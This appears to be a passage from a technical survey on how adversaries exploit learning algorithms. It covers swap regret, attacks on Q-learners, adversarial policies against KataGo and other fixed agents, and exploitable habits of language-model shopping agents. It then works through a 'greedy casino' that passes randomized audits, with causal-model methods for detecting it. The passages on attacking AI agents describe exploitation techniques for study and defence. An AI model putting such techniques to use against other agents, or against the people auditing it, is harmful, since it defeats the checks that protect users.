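Swap regret is a measure that detects this miss. Take all the rounds in which the learner played one particular option, and ask whether some other option would have done better in just those rounds. Do this for every option and add up the best improvements. In symbols,

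swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [r(π(iₜ), t) − r(iₜ, t)],

where iₜ is the option the learner played in round t, r is the reward an option would have given in that round, and π is any rule that replaces each option with another or leaves it alone. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace everything with the same option.

In the two-phase game, the learner played Right in 450 rounds, and Middle would have earned 1 more in each of them. No single replacement would have earned more over the rounds in which it played Left. The swap regret is therefore 450, although the regret against the best single option is zero.

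Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the optimizer's average payoff cannot stay above its commitment value. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's choice. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the optimizer played some mix of Top and Bottom. Because the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must have been nearly its best reply to that mix, so the optimizer got about what it would have got by announcing the mix in advance. The same holds for the learner's other options, and the average of these results cannot exceed the best of them.

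Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that a no-swap-regret learner is protected because it in effect keeps a separate set of totals for the rounds in which it chose each option. When it moves to Right, it starts a new set of totals, and Middle has the highest total almost at once. Middle's 500 rounds of bad results are in the totals for Left, so they no longer affect the learner's choice. Standard conversions turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, so ordinary learners can have the same protection.

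Some learners have low swap regret without any conversion. With only two options, ordinary regret covers every replacement rule except the one that exchanges them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from always playing the first and always playing the second, so if both of those are small, the swap regret is too. Deng and colleagues also show that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, any no-regret learner limits the optimizer to its commitment value. The coin game in the first section is such a game and has only two options, so a player who let EXP3 make the calls would lose almost nothing per round in the long run, even to an opponent who knew the algorithm.

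An opponent can turn the learner's remaining loss into its own gain. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies for doing this against a family of learners that includes multiplicative weights. For learners tuned in the usual way, the loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds and matches the known upper limit up to a constant factor.

Low swap regret can also take many rounds to protect a learner. In an example of Hartline's, the leader earns $1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 1 cent, if it plays Right when the leader plays Up, and nothing otherwise. The leader's commitment value is 0 because the learner's best response to Up is Right. But each time the learner mistakenly plays Left against Up, it loses only 1 cent while the leader gains $1. If the leader always plays Up and the learner makes this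 mistake in half the rounds, the learner's average swap regret is only half a cent per round, but the leader earns 50 cents per round.

In general, a learner needs low swap regret to be protected from exploitation. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for every algorithm without it, there is some game in which an optimizer averages substantially more per round than its commitment value. That game may be contrived, with a great many actions for the optimizer, so the result does not mean that such a learner will lose in the games it actually plays.

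### Where the protection stops

The theorem about swap regret covers one learner with fixed, known payoffs. Hartline notes that stronger conditions are needed when players have private information, as the buyer did, or when each round is a game with several moves. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that a learner with a limited budget cannot achieve low swap regret, but that another kind of algorithm can still limit the optimizer to a suitably adjusted commitment value.

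Several learners facing one optimizer are harder to protect than a single learner. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers on an online marketplace, each with its own pricing algorithm, and a marketplace owner who studies them all. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner can sometimes profit by changing its behaviour over time. Sellers who shared a secret source of random numbers could act as one learner and recover the two-player guarantee, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators restrict what they may share.

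Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that protect the sellers without shared randomness, provided that all of them take part. If one drops out, an extended version still keeps each remaining seller's swap regret low. In every round, the algorithms must find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in general. Collina and colleagues also prove that this difficulty is unavoidable, because any fast method of protecting the sellers jointly while keeping their ordinary regret low would give a fast method of finding Nash equilibria.

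An optimizer that knows both sides' payoffs can calculate its commitment value quickly, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes. Finding the best sequence of moves is harder because each move changes the learner's totals and therefore all its later replies. Deng and colleagues described this search as steering a point through a space with one dimension for each of the learner's options, and left it as an open problem. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) argues that the general problem is intractable. This difficulty gives a learner only limited protection, since the optimizer's schedules in the auction and the two-phase game are simple enough to work out by hand.

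An optimizer may also have to discover a good commitment through play. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), it can come close to its commitment value against any no-swap-regret learner in a number of rounds that grows moderately with the number of actions, but against some mean-based learners the number of rounds grows exponentially. No-swap-regret learners, which are the safest from manipulation, are therefore also the ones against which an optimizer can most easily find its best fixed strategy.

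### An attacker that tracks a Q-learner

The results so far are theorems about simple repeated games. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to study a game in which the situation changes from move to move. An attacker and a defender compete over a network of three connected computers. On each move, the attacker can attack one computer or do nothing, and the defender can protect one or do nothing. Protecting a computer makes a break-in less likely but still possible, and losing one computer affects the security of the others.

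The defender uses Q-learning, which Dezfouli and colleagues had also attacked. Here the algorithm has a separate estimate for each action in each state of the network, and it updates one of them after each move:

new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × (reward + 0.95 × best estimate in the next state).

The defender then chooses at random, giving options with higher estimates higher odds. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the odds favour the option with the highest estimate. A higher temperature makes the defender explore more.

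The attacker knows the game, the update formula and the temperature, and it sees every move, so it can keep an exact copy of the defender's estimates. Arslantas and colleagues treat this copy as part of the state of the world, alongside the condition of the three computers. The defender then becomes part of the attacker's environment, responding to the attacker's moves in a known way. The attacker plans ahead by using a neural network to estimate the future reward from each combination of the computers' condition and the defender's estimates.

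Arslantas and colleagues averaged results over 50 trials of 2,000 episodes each. The planning attacker consistently earned more than an attacker that was itself a Q-learner. It also beat a greedy attacker that had the same copy of the defender's estimates but used it only to maximize the reward from the next move. These two attackers could predict the defender equally well, so the planning attacker's extra reward came from looking further ahead, including at how each attack would change the defender's estimates. A larger neural network widened the advantage.

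At higher temperatures, where the defender explores more, the planning attacker's advantage over the Q-learning attacker shrank. Arslantas and colleagues interpret this as reduced vulnerability, but the attacker's total reward rose. A defender that chooses more randomly gives a planner less predictable behavior to exploit, though it also leaves the right computer unprotected more often.

The paper shows these differences as graphs. Its formal guarantee adds little because the bound on the planner's error contains factors that multiply to about six million at the discount rate used in the experiments. The evidence comes from simulations of one small network, with an attacker that knows far more than a real intruder usually would.

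### Opponents trained against fixed agents

Many game-playing programs stop learning before anyone uses them. They then have no update rule to exploit, but their policy is fixed, so an attacker can practise against it indefinitely. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues did this with simulated robots trained for two-player contests. In one contest, a runner had to get past a blocker. The blocker they trained collapsed on the ground in a position that made the runner fall over, without ever learning to block.

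In 2023, Tony Wang, Gleave and others attacked KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the adversary easily. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not detect the threat. Later defences helped only against attacks already known. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo after its developers had trained it on examples of this attack, and a newly trained adversary won 91% of games. They also tested a version trained through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and another with a different type of neural network, and new adversaries beat both.

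More recent attackers need less access. The attacker in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sees what the victim sees, but cannot see inside the victim's network or change its inputs, actions or rewards. A language model writes several candidate reward functions for training the attacker, a second model picks the one that worked best, and the cycle repeats. The attacker also learns to predict the victim's next action and trains more on the moments when a wrong move would hurt the victim most. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods achieved.

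*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that controls bystanders, such as a neutral unit in the strategy game StarCraft II or another car on a simulated road. The bystanders take no part in the victim's task and affect the victim only through their shared surroundings. Because the attacker has no access to the victim's rewards, Peng and colleagues trained it on two visible signs of failure, damage to the victim and delay in its task.

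In the reported experiments, the attack reduced the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps. In the driving simulator, the reductions were 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. The existing defences tested did not stop the attack. These results show direct losses, because the victims failed at the tasks they were trained for, whereas other experiments measure only how far an adversary steers choices. However, the results apply only to victims that do not adapt. A victim that kept learning might recover from any one attack, but an adversary could then target its update rule.

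### Habits of language-model agents

Language models that act for people also have regular habits, some of which would be easy to exploit. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers had AI agents shop for simulated customers. The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. A seller with a poor product could therefore profit by answering first.

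A predictable habit does not always lower the agent's reward. When Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play repeated games, GPT-4 responded to a single betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma by refusing to cooperate for the rest of the game. An opponent that knows this still has little to gain from betraying it early, because doing so ends the cooperation that benefits them both. In another game, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option. The other player's best reply is to give in, which gives GPT-4 the outcome it prefers. To show that a habit is a weakness, an experimenter has to let an opponent plan against it and then compare the agent's reward with what it would have received otherwise.

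## How can natural choices be made to lose while an audit finds nothing wrong?

An adversary that lowers people's rewards may have to hide it. Casino inspectors, for example, can test whether slot machines pay what the law requires. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a hypothetical "greedy casino" that pays its gamblers half the legal minimum and still passes a properly run randomized test.

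### The greedy casino

The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. By studying its customers, it has learned that whether a gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking together determine which machine the gambler will pick. Sober gamblers pick M1 when the lights are not blinking and M2 when they are. Drunk gamblers do the opposite. In a 2026 retelling, Bareinboim and colleagues explain that a gambler arrives at one machine of a pair, and only one of the two is blinking. Sober people are shy and prefer the machine that isn't blinking, while drunk people go for the one that is.

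Half the gamblers are drunk and the lights blink half the time, independently of each other, so the four possible situations are equally common. The gamblers do not know that drink and lights influence their choice. The casino does, and it installs machines with sensors that detect drunkenness, which the example assumes are perfect. It then sets this payout rule, in which bold marks the machine the gambler would naturally choose:

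| Situation | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | **10%** | 50% |
| Sober, lights on | 50% | **10%** |
| Drunk, lights off | 40% | **20%** |
| Drunk, lights on | **20%** | 40% |

In every situation, the casino pays least on the machine the gambler is about to play. People who choose M1 of their own accord are either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights on, and these are equally likely. Their observed win rate is therefore

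E[Y | M1] = (10% + 20%) / 2 = 15%.

The same calculation for M2 also gives 15%.

The law requires a win rate of at least 30%. The state's inspectors suspect that the casino might pay them more generously than its customers, so they recruit gamblers from the casino floor, pay them to play, and assign each one a machine by chance. A recruit sent to M1 could be in any of the four situations, so the randomized win rates are

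E[Y | do(M1)] = (10% + 50% + 40% + 20%) / 4 = 30%,

E[Y | do(M2)] = (50% + 10% + 20% + 40%) / 4 = 30%.

The casino passes the audit because the inspectors assign recruits to machines at random and look only at the average win rate. Half the recruits play the machine they would have picked anyway and win 15% of the time, while the rest play the other machine and win 45% of the time. The average is 30%, exactly the required rate. The inspectors could have found the gap by recording which machine each recruit intended to play.

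In the retelling, some suspicious patrons have already counted wins on the floor and found the 15% rate. The state rejects their figure because it comes from observation rather than an experiment. This is often a good objection. If doctors prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthy, well-nourished patients who would have recovered anyway, their records will make the drug look better than it is, and a randomized trial will correct the error. But the patrons wanted to know how often customers win, not what causes a win, and counting was the right way to find that out.

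### Why standard algorithms find no better machine

Bareinboim and colleagues also tried epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling, UCB and EXP3 on the two machines. Even after many rounds, all four chose the better machine about as often as a coin flip would. These algorithms choose based on each machine's past payouts. Their choices don't depend on whether the gambler is drunk or the lights are blinking, so each machine pays them 30% on average, just as it paid the inspectors' recruits, and more data only confirms that the averages are equal.

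A gambler who always played the machine they were not about to choose would win 45% of the time. No policy could do better, even with full knowledge of the lights, the drinking and the payout rule, because the rejected machine is the better one in all four situations. Over 1,000 pulls, a standard algorithm would win 150 fewer times on average than this policy, and Thompson sampling fell short by almost exactly that many in simulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as linear regret, meaning that the loss grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

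The guarantees in the previous section do not help here. The algorithms have no regret on average against the best single machine, because both machines pay out on 30% of their pulls. They also have no swap regret, because an algorithm that had played M2 in every round where it played M1 would still have won 30% of those rounds. A gambler who follows impulse has swap regret of 0.30 per pull, because the gambler's choices, unlike the algorithms', carry information about the situation.

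Still, the algorithms win twice as often as the gamblers, as would anyone who chose a machine by flipping a coin or played M1 every night regardless of mood. The casino can pay less than the legal minimum only to people who choose a machine based on how they feel.

### How much a casino can hide

The published example uses one particular set of payouts. The following generalization is an addition to it, but it needs only arithmetic. Suppose there are K machines, the inspectors require a randomized win rate of m, and the casino pays at rate p on the machine it expects the gambler to choose. In each situation the K win rates can add up to Km, so the other machines can average

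(Km − p) / (K − 1).

In the greedy casino, K is 2, m is 30% and p averages 15%, which leaves 45% for the other machine. The casino could also have lowered p to zero and raised the other machine's payout to 60%. Gamblers who follow their impulse would then never win, but the inspectors would still measure (0% + 60%) / 2 = 30%.

A stricter law helps only if it raises m above 1 − 1/K. Up to that point, p can be zero because the other machines can make up the shortfall without paying out more than 100% of the time. If the law requires a rate of 75%, a casino with two machines has to let its customers win at least half the time, but a casino with four can let them lose every time, provided that the other three machines always pay.

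The casino also needs its customers to divide fairly evenly between the machines. Suppose 70% of them are naturally drawn to M1, and the casino uses the 0% and 60% payouts. Recruits assigned to M1 would win only 0.3 × 60% = 18% of the time, and M1 would fail the inspection. The casino could bring M1's randomized rate back to 30% by having it pay every time a gambler was drawn to M2. If more than 70% were drawn to M1, the casino would also have to pay some of the gamblers who chose it naturally. This is a good reason for the casino in the 2026 retelling to hand out free drinks and set the lights so that each situation comes up equally often.

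Perfect prediction is less important. If the casino predicts the gambler's choice correctly a share q of the time, a gambler at one of two machines wins at the rate

q × p + (1 − q) × (2m − p).

With m at 30%, this gives:

| Correct predictions (q) | Gamblers' win rate if the casino pays 15% on the predicted machine and 45% on the other | Gamblers' win rate if it pays 0% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
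| 75% | 22.5% | 15% |
| 100% | 15% | 0% |

The inspectors measure a 30% win rate in every row, because random assignment sends half the recruits to the predicted machine whether or not the prediction is right. At 50% accuracy the casino is guessing, and its customers win at the legal minimum rate. At 75% accuracy, a casino with the harsher payouts takes as much from its customers as the original casino does with perfect sensors. Even 55% accuracy would lower their win rate to 27%, below the legal minimum.

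### Four machines

Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, enlarged the casino to four machines, numbered 0 to 3. Drink and lights again determine the natural choice, and each of the four situations now leads to a different machine:

| Situation | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | **20%** | 60% | 50% | 30% |
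| Sober, lights on | 30% | **20%** | 60% | 50% |
| Drunk, lights off | 50% | 30% | **20%** | 60% |
| Drunk, lights on | 60% | 50% | 30% | **20%** |

Gamblers win 20% of the time on whichever machine they choose. An investigator who assigns gamblers to machines at random measures a 40% win rate on every machine and clears the casino, because the legal minimum is 30%. By the formula above, the casino could still have passed if it had kept gamblers at 20% and cut the average win rate on the three machines each gambler doesn't choose from about 47% to 33%.

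The best attainable win rate is 60%, so a standard algorithm that wins 40% of the time falls short by 0.20 wins per pull. The best machine is also harder to find here than in the two-machine casino. A gambler who rejects the machine they are drawn to and picks one of the other three at random wins about 47% of the time. Reaching 60% requires knowing which of the three to play. In this table, it is always the machine after the one the gambler is drawn to, with machine 0 following machine 3.

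### When observed and randomized data disagree

In both casinos, the machines look equally good on the floor and equally good in the inspectors' trial. One might suspect that the trap depends on these ties. Bareinboim and colleagues deny this and give a second payout rule for two machines, which they call "paradoxical switching":

| Situation | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|
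| Sober, lights off | **40%** | 60% |
| Sober, lights on | 30% | **10%** |
| Drunk, lights off | 30% | **20%** |
| Drunk, lights on | **40%** | 60% |

The two kinds of data now favour different machines:

| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate | 40% | 15% |
| Randomized win rate | 35% | 37.5% |

On the casino floor, M1 seems far better because gamblers choose it only in the two situations where it pays 40%, and choose M2 only in the two where it pays 10% or 20%. They never play M2 when it pays 60%, but the inspectors' recruits do, so M2 comes out slightly ahead in the trial.

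Neither the floor data nor the trial leads to the best way to play. Someone who trusted the floor data and always played M1 would win 35% of the time, because they would also be playing it in the situations where it wins 30% of the time. Someone who trusted the trial and always played M2 would win 37.5%. But M2 is the better machine only for gamblers drawn to M1, who would win 60% of the time on M2 and 40% on M1. Those drawn to M2 would win 30% on M1 and 15% on M2. Always playing the machine one isn't drawn to therefore wins (60% + 30%) / 2 = 45% of the time. This casino also breaks the law without failing the inspection, because both machines pass the 30% test comfortably while ordinary customers win 27.5% of the time overall.

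Forney and colleagues describe a four-machine version in which one machine pays out 50% of the time when gamblers are assigned to machines at random, more than any other machine. It is the best choice only for gamblers who were already going to play it.

Observed and randomized data can also disagree when nobody is trying to exploit the learner. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic whose doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment B to everyone else. With one choice of numbers for the model, 37.5% of the patients on B recover and none of those on A do. In a randomized trial, 40% would recover on A and 30% on B. A looks useless in the records because the doctors give it only to patients whom neither treatment can help.

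The clinic's trial leads to the right choice because no patient does worse on A than on B. In the casino, a randomized trial misleads gamblers because the better machine depends on the situation.

### How realistic is the casino?

In the 2026 retelling, Bareinboim and colleagues call the situation "far from contrived" and cite research showing that much human decision-making happens below the level of awareness. That research makes it plausible that gamblers would not know why they prefer a machine, but it doesn't show that a casino could predict their preference from two yes-or-no facts. The casino doesn't need to predict perfectly to profit, though, and because it controls the lights, it only has to detect drunkenness.

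The assumption that people's habits stay stable is more demanding. The casino is a fixed adversary, so it relies on people choosing among the new machines as they did among the old ones, and continuing to do so while they lose. If its regulars became suspicious and chose at random, it would have to pay them 30%. If they all did the opposite of what they felt like doing, it would pay them 45%, three times what it had planned. A real casino would presumably notice and change the payouts, which would make it an adaptive adversary.

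Actual gambling rules would make the scheme hard to carry out. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires that a game's outcome depend only on chance, the player's skill or both. A machine that adjusted its odds to the player's drunkenness would seem to violate this. Machines may use certain facts about players, such as their skill or spending, to decide which games to offer them, but every game must meet the same minimum payout. The board's laboratory can also take working models apart, and the manufacturer must certify under penalty of perjury that the laboratory's account of how the machine works is correct. This kind of inspection could reveal the payout rule itself, and so uncover the trap, without measuring any win rates.

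Britain has similar rules for online games. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 7* forbids "adaptive behaviour", which includes any automatic or manual intervention that changes the odds during play. In its *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards*, the Commission also expects operators to compare what a game actually returns to players with the advertised rate, and suggests doing this daily using the last 30 days of play.

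Such monitoring is an official version of the suspicious patrons' check, and it would catch the greedy casino. Real regulators usually set limits on the share of stakes that a game returns, not the share of plays that win, but one can be calculated from the other if the payout is known. If a $1 play pays $2.50 when it wins, a 30% win rate returns 75% of the money staked, which is Nevada's minimum. The casino's customers, who win 15% of the time, would get back only 37.5%.

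Monitoring of real play can still miss losses if it combines too much data, as the Gambling Commission warns operators. In the paradoxical-switching casino, for example, the win rate across the whole floor is 27.5%, which would meet a legal minimum of 25%, even though people who choose M2 win only 15% of the time.

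## What do causal models show about this vulnerability?

The greedy casino's patrons won 15% of the time, while the state inspectors' recruits won 30%. Both figures were correct, and a structural causal model explains why they differ. When there are two machines, the model also shows how to calculate from both figures how often gamblers would win if they went against their impulse.

### The casino as a set of equations

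A structural causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. Bareinboim and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, in which the model has four parts: background variables, whose causes lie outside the model; the variables that the model explains; one equation for each explained variable; and probabilities for the background variables.

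The casino's main background variables are drink (D) and lights (B). D is 1 if the gambler is drunk and 0 if sober, B is 1 if the lights are blinking and 0 if they are not, and each is 1 half the time. The model explains which machine the gambler plays (X) and whether the gambler wins (Y):

X ← D ⊕ B

Y ← 1 if R < p(X, D, B), and 0 otherwise.

The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". X is 0 for M1 and 1 for M2, so gamblers play M2 if they are drunk or the lights are blinking, but M1 if both or neither are true. The function p is the casino's payout table. R is a further background variable, a random number between 0 and 1. If the table gives a 10% chance of winning, the gambler wins when R is below 0.1. (The published example gives only the win rates, and R is a simple way to turn them into wins and losses.)

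The arrows show the direction of cause and effect in the equations. Moving a gambler to the other machine can change the result, but changing the result would not affect which machine the gambler plays.

Drink and lights appear in both equations. An unmeasured variable that influences both the choice and the reward is an unobserved confounder. Bareinboim and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that whether a variable is unobserved depends on the observer. The casino observes drink and lights, but the inspectors record only machines and wins. The casino can exploit its customers because it knows more than they do about the causes of their choices.

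An intervention replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the others unchanged. When the inspectors send a recruit to M1, they replace "X ← D ⊕ B" with "X ← M1". This intervention is written do(M1). The equation for Y does not change, so the machine still adjusts its odds to the recruit's drunkenness and the lights.

### Which arrow randomization removes

A causal graph shows the same model with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For free play, the casino's graph has three arrows:

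- from drink and lights to the machine played
- from drink and lights to the result
- from the machine played to the result

The choice of machine and the result are therefore connected in two ways. The choice affects the result directly, and drink and lights affect both. The observed win rate of 15% reflects both connections, because people who choose M1 do so only in certain situations.

Random assignment removes the first arrow because a coin now decides which machine a recruit plays, regardless of drink or lights. The other two arrows remain, so recruits still win more often in some situations than in others. But those sent to M1 face the same mix of situations as those sent to M2, so the trial measures the effect of the machine alone. It also discards the information in the gamblers' own choices, which the casino uses against them.

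A causal graph contains less information than the equations behind it. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that an arrow means only that one variable may affect another, while a missing arrow rules out an effect. A generous casino that always paid best on the machine each gambler preferred would have the same graph as the greedy one, so telling them apart requires data.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

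A gambler about to play M1 might ask how often people in the same position would win on M2. Neither graph alone is enough to answer this question, because "about to play M1" describes free play and "win on M2" describes an intervention. The question is counterfactual because it concerns the result of an action other than the one the person would naturally take.

In the notation for such questions, Y_x is the result that would follow if x replaced the equation for the machine while the background variables stayed as they were. The intent-specific reward E[Y_x | i] is the average of Y_x over the occasions when the natural choice is i. Someone who knows the whole model can calculate it in three steps:

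1. Use the natural choice as evidence about the background. A gambler drawn to M1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights on, and these are equally likely.
2. Replace the equation for X with "X ← M2".
3. Work out the result. M2 pays 50% of the time in the first situation and 40% in the second, so the average is 45%.

A gambler's natural choice is useful evidence even if they have never thought about drink or lights, because it rules out two of the four situations. In the four-machine casino, the choice follows X ← B + 2D, so it identifies the situation exactly. Forney and colleagues therefore describe the agent's intent as a proxy for the unobserved confounders.

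Statisticians and economists studied this kind of quantity long before the casino example, under the name "effect of treatment on the treated". *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) describes a patient who has taken a painful dose of a serum and wonders how likely recovery would have been on a lower dose. The recovery rate of randomly selected patients on the lower dose might be misleading, because this patient belongs to a group that doctors judged to need the treatment.

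Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, according to whether they involve seeing, doing or imagining:

| Level | Question about M1 | Data that answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How often do people who choose M1 win? | Records of free play | 15% |
| Doing | How often would people win if chance sent them to M1? | A randomized trial | 30% |
| Imagining | How often would people drawn to M2 win on M1? | In general, neither of these | 45% |

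According to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Sales records, for example, cannot show what would happen if a shop changed its prices, because customers would respond to the change. Elias Bareinboim and others later gave this rule a mathematical basis. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes their theorem as showing that observational data cannot settle higher-level questions for almost all structural causal models.

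The rule describes each level as a whole, and some individual questions are exceptions. For example, if there are only two options, records of free play and a randomized trial together determine the intent-specific rewards.

### Solving for the missing win rate

To see how, sort the gamblers by natural choice. If the inspectors could send everyone to machine x, the overall win rate would be the average of each group's win rate on x, weighted by the size of the group:

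E[Y | do(x)] = Σᵢ P(i) · E[Y_x | i],

where P(i) is the share of occasions on which the natural choice is i. A trial estimates the left-hand side because chance gives the recruits on each machine the same mix of natural choices as the casino floor.

Records of free play supply one term on the right. People drawn to x would have played x anyway, so their win rate on x is the observed one:

E[Y_x | i = x] = E[Y | x].

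This is the consistency axiom. It assumes that a machine pays a gambler the same whether the gambler chose it or an inspector did.

In the two-machine casino, half the gamblers are drawn to each machine. For M1, the equation is therefore

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E[Y_M1 | i = M2],

which gives

E[Y_M1 | i = M2] = (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45.

The calculation for M2 is identical, so gamblers win only 15% of the time on whichever machine they are drawn to and would win 45% of the time on the other.

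This calculation needs only the patrons' count and the inspectors' trial. It doesn't require the payout table or any knowledge that drink and lights matter. The state dismissed the patrons' figure because it was observational, but could have exposed the casino's scheme by combining that figure with the trial.

The same method resolves the "paradoxical switching" casino, where M1 has the higher win rate in the floor records but M2 has the higher win rate in the trial. People drawn to M1 would win (0.375 − 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 60% of the time on M2, compared with 40% on M1. People drawn to M2 would win (0.35 − 0.40 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 30% of the time on M1, compared with 15% on M2.

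The two sets of data have to describe the same people and the same payout rule. An impossible answer suggests that they don't. If patrons had counted a 70% win rate on M1 and the trial had found 30%, the missing rate would be (0.30 − 0.70 × 0.5) / 0.5 = −10%. The calculation also magnifies errors, especially when few people are drawn to the other machine. With an even split, an error of 2 percentage points in the trial becomes 4 points in the answer. If only a tenth of gamblers were drawn to the other machine, it would become 20 points.

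Even with two machines, some counterfactual questions can't be answered from these data. One is whether M2 would have paid a gambler who followed an impulse to play M1 and lost. The chance is about 35% if a single random number R decides the result on both machines, and about 45% if each machine draws its own number. Both versions of the casino produce the same floor records, trial results and intent-specific rewards, so more data of these kinds couldn't distinguish them. The difference matters to someone looking back on a particular loss, but someone deciding what to play next needs only the averages.

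### Why three or more machines leave too many unknowns

Each machine has one averaging equation. With K machines, each equation has K − 1 unknown terms, one for each group of people drawn to another machine. Two machines give two equations with two unknowns, three give three equations with six, and four give four equations with twelve.

In the four-machine casino, the equation for machine 0 is

0.40 = 0.25 × (0.20 + a + b + c),

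where a, b and c are the win rates on machine 0 of people drawn to machines 1, 2 and 3. The data therefore show that a, b and c add up to 1.40. The true values are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, but 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 would fit equally well, as would 1.00, 0.40 and 0. Taken singly, each of the three could be anything from 0 to 1.

The missing information affects how a gambler should play. In this casino, the machine after the one a gambler is drawn to pays 60% of the time, and the machine before it pays 30%. If a second casino swapped these two rates, its customers would still win 20% of the time on every machine, and its inspectors would still measure 40%. But a gambler who always plays the machine after the one they are drawn to would win 60% of the time in the first casino and 30% in the second.

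The existing data do show that gamblers should stop following their impulse. Playing one of the other three machines at random would win about 47% of the time in either casino, since (4 × 0.40 − 0.20) / 3 ≈ 0.47. But the data can't show which of the three is best.

Measuring the confounders can fill the gap. Shpitser and Pearl show that if z stands for a set of measured variables that accounts for all the confounding, then

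E[Y_x | i] = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] · P(z | i).

In words, this is the win rate on x, averaged over the situations in which people are drawn to i. In either casino, recording drink and lights on the floor would not be enough, because gamblers in the same situation all choose the same machine. For instance, nobody who is sober with the lights off chooses M2, so the floor records contain no win rate for that combination. The inspectors would have to record either drink and lights during their trial or each recruit's natural choice before assigning a machine. Forney and colleagues prove that recording the natural choice is sufficient for any number of options.

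### The gap as a test for exploitation

Forney and colleagues measure confounding by the difference between the randomized and observed win rates. Rearranging the averaging equation shows what this gap contains:

E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y | x] = Σ P(i) · (E[Y_x | i] − E[Y | x]),

where the sum runs over every natural choice i other than x. Each term compares people drawn to some other machine with people drawn to x, when both play x. In the two-machine casino, there is one such term for each machine, 0.5 × (45% − 15%), so the gap is 15 points.

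With two machines, a gap of zero on one of them means both groups would do equally well on it. If the gap is zero on both, a gambler's natural choice carries no usable information about average reward, so the gambler should play whichever machine did better in the trial.

Both machines need to be checked, because the gap between observed and randomized payout rates may appear on only one. Suppose M1 pays everyone 30% of the time, while M2 pays 10% of the time to people drawn to it and 50% to everyone else. If the two groups are equally large, M1 shows no gap, but M2 has an observed rate of 10% and a randomized rate of 30%. A gambler who always went against impulse would win 40% of the time, and one who always followed it would win 20%.

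With three machines, the terms in the sum can cancel. Suppose a third of gamblers are drawn to each of machines A, B and C, and the intent-specific rewards are as follows:

| Natural choice | Win rate on A | Win rate on B | Win rate on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.4** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | **0.4** | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.4** |

People who follow their impulse win 40% of the time on every machine. The win rate in a trial is also 40% on every machine, because 20%, 40% and 60% average 40%. Although the two rates match, a gambler who always played the machine after the one they were drawn to would win 60% of the time. The match does show that these gamblers lose nothing by following their impulse, compared with being sent to a machine at random.

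The test also misses mistreatment that doesn't depend on what people choose. A casino with two machines could pay sober gamblers 50% of the time and drunk gamblers 10%, whichever machine they played. If choices followed the greedy casino's equation, half the people choosing each machine would be drunk, so the observed and randomized win rates would both be 30%.

Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. The original casino's 15-point gap would be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after about 60 plays of a machine on the floor and 60 in the trial. A casino that predicted choices only slightly better than guessing might pay its customers 27% of the time and the inspectors' recruits 30%. Detecting that 3-point gap at the same threshold would take about 1,800 plays of each kind.

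In the paradoxical-switching casino, the observed rate on M1 is 5 points higher than the randomized rate, so people seem to choose M1 at good moments. But they would still do better on M2, so a gambler can't tell which machine is better just from whether the observed rate is above or below the randomized rate.

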